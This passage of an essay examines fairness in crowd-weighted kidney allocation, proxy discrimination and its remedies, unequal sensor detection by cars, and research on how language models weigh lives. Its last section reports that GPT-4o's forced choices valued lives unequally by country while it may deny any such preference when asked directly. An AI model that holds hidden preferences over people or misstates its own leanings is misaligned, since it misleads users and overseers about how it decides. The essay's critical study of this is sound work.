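Freedman and colleagues then gave each of the three categories two possible values. Patients were thirty or seventy years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight profiles and twenty-eight possible pairs. Another 289 people saw all the pairs and had to choose which patient in each should get a single kidney.

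To combine the 8,092 answers, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each profile $i$ a positive score $p_i$, and the probability that a respondent prefers profile $i$ to profile $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The computer searches for the scores that best fit the answers. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers could give the most popular profile a score of 1.

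| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

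For the healthy thirty-year-old and the healthy seventy-year-old who both rarely drank, the model predicts that about 93 per cent of respondents, or 1 / (1 + 0.070), would choose the younger one. Respondents could not ask for a coin toss, so these scores have the same weakness as the Moral Machine's effects, and they could not express doubt either. Six of the twenty people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys lacked confidence in their judgments, but a Bradley-Terry model counts a hesitant choice as much as a confident one.

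Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to let a high score outweigh an extra transplant, because their respondents had never compared two patients of one kind with three of another. Their program therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the matchings that reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Even so, the scores made a large difference. In twenty simulations of five years each, the ordinary software matched about 62 per cent of patients, whatever their profile. The new program matched the same share overall, but matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this difference came from pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other patients usually found a match under either program.

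The researchers also replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the results hardly changed. In a tie-break, only the order of the profiles matters. An engineer therefore cannot make an illegitimate feature harmless by giving it a tiny weight, because even a tiny weight is enough to decide between two otherwise equal patients.

Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights for real patients. They concede that leaving race out of the profiles may still allow "more subtle and hidden forms of bias".

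### Why deleting a feature is not enough

Bias can work through a proxy, which *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines as a part of a model that influences its results and is statistically associated with a protected characteristic. Both conditions are necessary. Patients' surnames may reveal their ethnic origin, but they are not a proxy in a model that doesn't use them.

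In an invented example, a crowd rates patients who need a kidney. Being wealthy adds 0.5 to a patient's rating. Living near the hospital adds 0.2, because those patients can attend check-ups more easily. Seventy of the hundred patients who live near the hospital are wealthy, compared with ten of the hundred who live far away.

The engineer decides that wealth is illegitimate and deletes it from her data. She then fits a model to the crowd's ratings using only distance. The average rating is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.55, for patients who live near the hospital, and 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, for the others. The model's weight on distance is the whole difference between these averages, 0.5, instead of 0.2.

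The general calculation follows from two equations in Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, which examines race in American bail decisions. Write $A$ for the excluded feature, $X$ for the one that stays, and $c$ for the average rise in $A$ when $X$ rises by one. Leaving out constants and random error,

$$\text{rating} = aA + bX \quad\text{and}\quad A = cX,$$

$$\text{so}\quad \text{rating} = (b + ac)X.$$

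In the example, $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The new weight is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. More than half of that weight comes from the crowd's preference for wealthy people.

Deletion also changes which individuals are favoured. A poor woman near the hospital now benefits from having rich neighbours, and a rich man in the countryside loses the advantage the crowd wanted to give him. But poor patients are still worse off as a group, because only thirty of the 120 live near the hospital, compared with seventy of the eighty wealthy ones.

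An excluded feature can return through proxies in real algorithms. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied software that recommends which defendants in New York City to release before trial. Although its training data did not include race, the software recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

If $c$ is zero, deletion works perfectly, and a survey's designer can make it zero. Freedman and colleagues showed respondents every combination of age, drinking and illness, so none of the three was correlated with another in the profiles. That protects the weights only against features that the profiles contain. Respondents who read about a man who has five drinks a day may imagine someone poor, or someone of a particular race, and favour him less for that reason. The relevant $c$ is then the correlation that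 respondents assume, which the designer cannot observe. The correlation among real patients matters too, because even a fair weight for drinking will disadvantage whichever groups drink more. The law may treat that as indirect discrimination if the rule lacks a sufficient justification.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is to delete the proxies along with the feature. The engineer would then drop distance too, even though living near the hospital is a real advantage. Yang and Dobbie argue that nearly every input to a bail algorithm is correlated with race, so deleting every correlate would leave nothing useful. They find that designers in practice exclude some correlates and keep others without any clear principle. Several leave out education and employment because they are correlated with race, but all the tools in the survey keep some measure of past crime, which may partly reflect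 whom the police choose to arrest.

A combination of harmless details can also reveal an excluded feature. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes research from 2009 that could predict Facebook users' sexual orientation from their friends. But *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) warns that excluding close proxies may increase disparities when a person makes the final decision. If the score gives a prejudiced doctor little information about a patient, for example, he may rely on his prejudice instead.

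The second remedy puts the illegitimate feature back into the model. Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose it in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* as a way to remove proxy effects while keeping more predictive accuracy than deleting the proxies would. The engineer first fits the model with wealth included, so wealth gets its own weight of 0.5 and distance keeps its weight of 0.2. When she uses the model, she enters the same value for everyone's wealth, such as the population average. Wealth then adds the same amount to each score and cannot change anyone's place in the ranking.

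To see the difference, suppose the crowd also gives 0.3 for a long wait, which is unrelated to wealth or distance. One patient lives near the hospital and has just joined the list. The other lives far away and has waited for years.

| What the engineer does | Weight for living near | Weight for a long wait | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes wealth | 0.5 | 0.3 | The patient who lives near |
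| Fits with wealth, then holds it constant | 0.2 | 0.3 | The patient who has waited |

If both patients were equally wealthy, the crowd would choose the one who has waited. Deleting wealth gives the kidney to the other patient, and holding wealth constant corrects that mistake. But if distance were the only feature left, both methods would rank the patients in the same order, because any positive weight on living near the hospital puts the nearest patients first.

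Pope and Sydnor tested their method on an American programme that predicts which unemployed people will use up their benefits. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) reports that the method lowered the share of Black jobseekers in the high-risk group from 22 to 16 per cent, but also made the predictions less accurate. Lower accuracy matters much less for a crowd's verdict, where accuracy only means agreement with the crowd. An engineer who has decided that the crowd should not favour the wealthy loses nothing of value when her model stops predicting that preference.

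The researcher's main difficulty is that she needs data on the feature she wants to exclude. Van Landeghem and colleagues report that European employment services, to comply with privacy law, have adopted rules against including sex, age or ethnicity in their models. In a survey, she would have to show respondents the patients' wealth or race and record how much it swayed them. Some respondents would refuse to choose on such grounds, and others would hide a prejudice that still affected how they judged the drinker. Leaving race out, as Freedman and colleagues did, is more comfortable, but then she cannot separate respondents' judgments about drinking from their judgments about the sort of person who drinks.

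Holding a feature constant also leaves real differences between groups in place. In a hypothetical example by Yang and Dobbie, using race directly produces a gap of 60 percentage points between the average predicted risks of Black and white defendants. Holding race constant reduces the gap to 27 points. The rest remains because more of the Black defendants have criminal records. If biased policing produced those records, the method does not correct for that bias.

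The third remedy is to constrain the outcomes. Suppose the hospital has 40 kidneys for the 200 patients, who have all waited equally long. If it draws lots among those who live nearby, 28 kidneys will go to wealthy patients on average and 12 to poor ones. To give both groups kidneys at the same rate, it would have to reserve 16 for the wealthy and 24 for the poor. If it still favours nearby patients within each group, 16 of the 70 wealthy patients nearby will get a kidney, and so will 24 of the 30 poor ones. A wealthy patient nearby then has a 23 per cent chance, and a poor patient in the same street has an 80 per cent chance.

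So the hospital achieves equal rates by using the feature it had excluded. If that feature were sex instead of wealth, this could be direct discrimination. Equal averages can also hide unfair treatment within a group, as *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* points out. The hospital could give the poor group's kidneys to whichever poor patients the doctors liked best without changing the totals.

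Outcomes can also be equal in different ways, and these can conflict. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS rejected ProPublica's standard of fairness. Another standard requires that a given score mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect prediction can satisfy both standards.

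For a rule built from crowd judgments, the best of the three methods is usually to fit the model with the illegitimate feature and then hold that feature constant. This removes the preference that nobody should act on and keeps the weights people gave for other reasons. Outcomes are more useful as a warning. If poor patients still get far fewer kidneys, the hospital should look for the feature responsible and ask whether it deserves its weight before considering reserving kidneys by wealth.

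### When sensors detect some people less well

A car's software can ignore every personal feature and still protect people unequally, because the car can only avoid people whom its sensors detect in time. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour, takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 21 metres to stop. If the sensors detect an adult 25 metres ahead, the car stops in time. If they detect a small child only at 15 metres, the car hits her at about 32 kilometres an hour.

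Any count of victims also leaves out people whom the sensors miss. If a skidding car must hit either two people or three, and it detects only one of the three, a program that minimises deaths will steer towards the three. Nobody has given the undetected people's lives a lower weight, so the car would probably comply with a ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

Evidence from other software shows that an acceptable average can hide large differences between groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2018 test by Buolamwini and Gebru in which face-analysis software misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. He suggests that developers may have trained some image-recognition systems only on pictures of white men. The test figures don't show how often a car in 2026 misses a dark-skinned pedestrian, a child or someone in a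 wheelchair, because they are old and concern faces, while a car needs to find bodies and may combine cameras with radar or lasers.

The maker has to compare how early the car detects each group, in daylight and at night, using test recordings of people whose age, sex, skin colour and use of mobility aids the testers have noted. The engineers therefore need to record in their tests the same features that they keep out of the car's decisions. Without these records, they would not know that the car brakes late for children.

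They can often fix the problem without classifying anybody on the road. At 40 kilometres an hour, the car in the example needs about 14 metres to stop, so it would stop in time for both the child and the adult. Setting the speed to suit the people the sensors detect latest treats everyone equally in a way that ignoring their features does not.

### How language models weigh lives

A large language model learns from a vast quantity of human writing, not from a list of features that someone gives it. Developers usually then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. Preferences about whose life matters more can enter at either stage without anyone choosing them.

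In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in language models. They gave each model pairs of short descriptions of states of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. They then used a statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the language model prefers it.

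To compare lives, they varied the number of people as well as their country. They then fitted a curve for each country $X$,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives, $a_X$ measures how much additional lives matter and $b_X$ is the utility of a single life. From the curves they worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The model also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues add that if someone asks it directly, it may deny preferring any country's people.

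They regard the forced choices as evidence of hidden values, but a forced choice can make a very slight leaning, or a reaction to a word, look like a firm preference. Only the direct question lets the model answer that all lives count equally. Bigman and Gray found a similar contrast in people, who mostly saved women when they had to pick a sex but nearly all chose equal treatment when they could. Few would conclude that those people secretly valued men less and were lying when they asked for equality.

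The curve can then enlarge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than a single American one, and that $a$ for American lives is 0.5. The number of American lives with the same utility as one Japanese life is

$$e^{1.15/0.5} = e^{2.3} \approx 10.$$

If $a$ were 1, the exchange rate would be about 3, with the same difference between single lives. A ratio of ten to one may therefore mean that the model gives little weight to additional lives, as well as favouring Japan. A hospital choosing between one patient from each country would need the difference for single lives, which the ratio does not give.

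These preferences also might not affect a real decision. The model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, not whom it would rescue. Mazeika and colleagues also tested some open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models picked the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is some evidence that the utilities carry over to open-ended answers, but weak evidence about rescues, where developers have probably trained the models much harder to treat people equally.

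The result is still a concern, because a model without any leaning should have produced ratios close to one. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more similar as the models got larger, which they attribute to overlapping training data. A hospital might therefore not escape a bias by switching to another company's model. But GPT-4o is now old, and anyone who wants to use a newer model has to test that model.

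The research is less helpful for sex and age, because *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* measures how closely models match the crowd's forced choices. To test whether sex affects a model's decisions, a researcher should write pairs of cases that differ only in sex, allow equal treatment as an answer, and check whether the decisions change.

Removing the words "man" and "Japanese" from a prompt would not exclude those features, because a name, a hospital or a turn of phrase can reveal them. This is the proxy problem again, with far more features than anyone could list. Mazeika and colleagues propose changing the model's preferences instead. They built a simulated citizens' assembly from American census profiles, collected its preferences and trained a model to match them, which they say reduced the model's political bias. The assembly's preferences are also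 an aggregated judgment, so before using them to decide whom to save, someone would have to check which personal features the simulated citizens had relied on.
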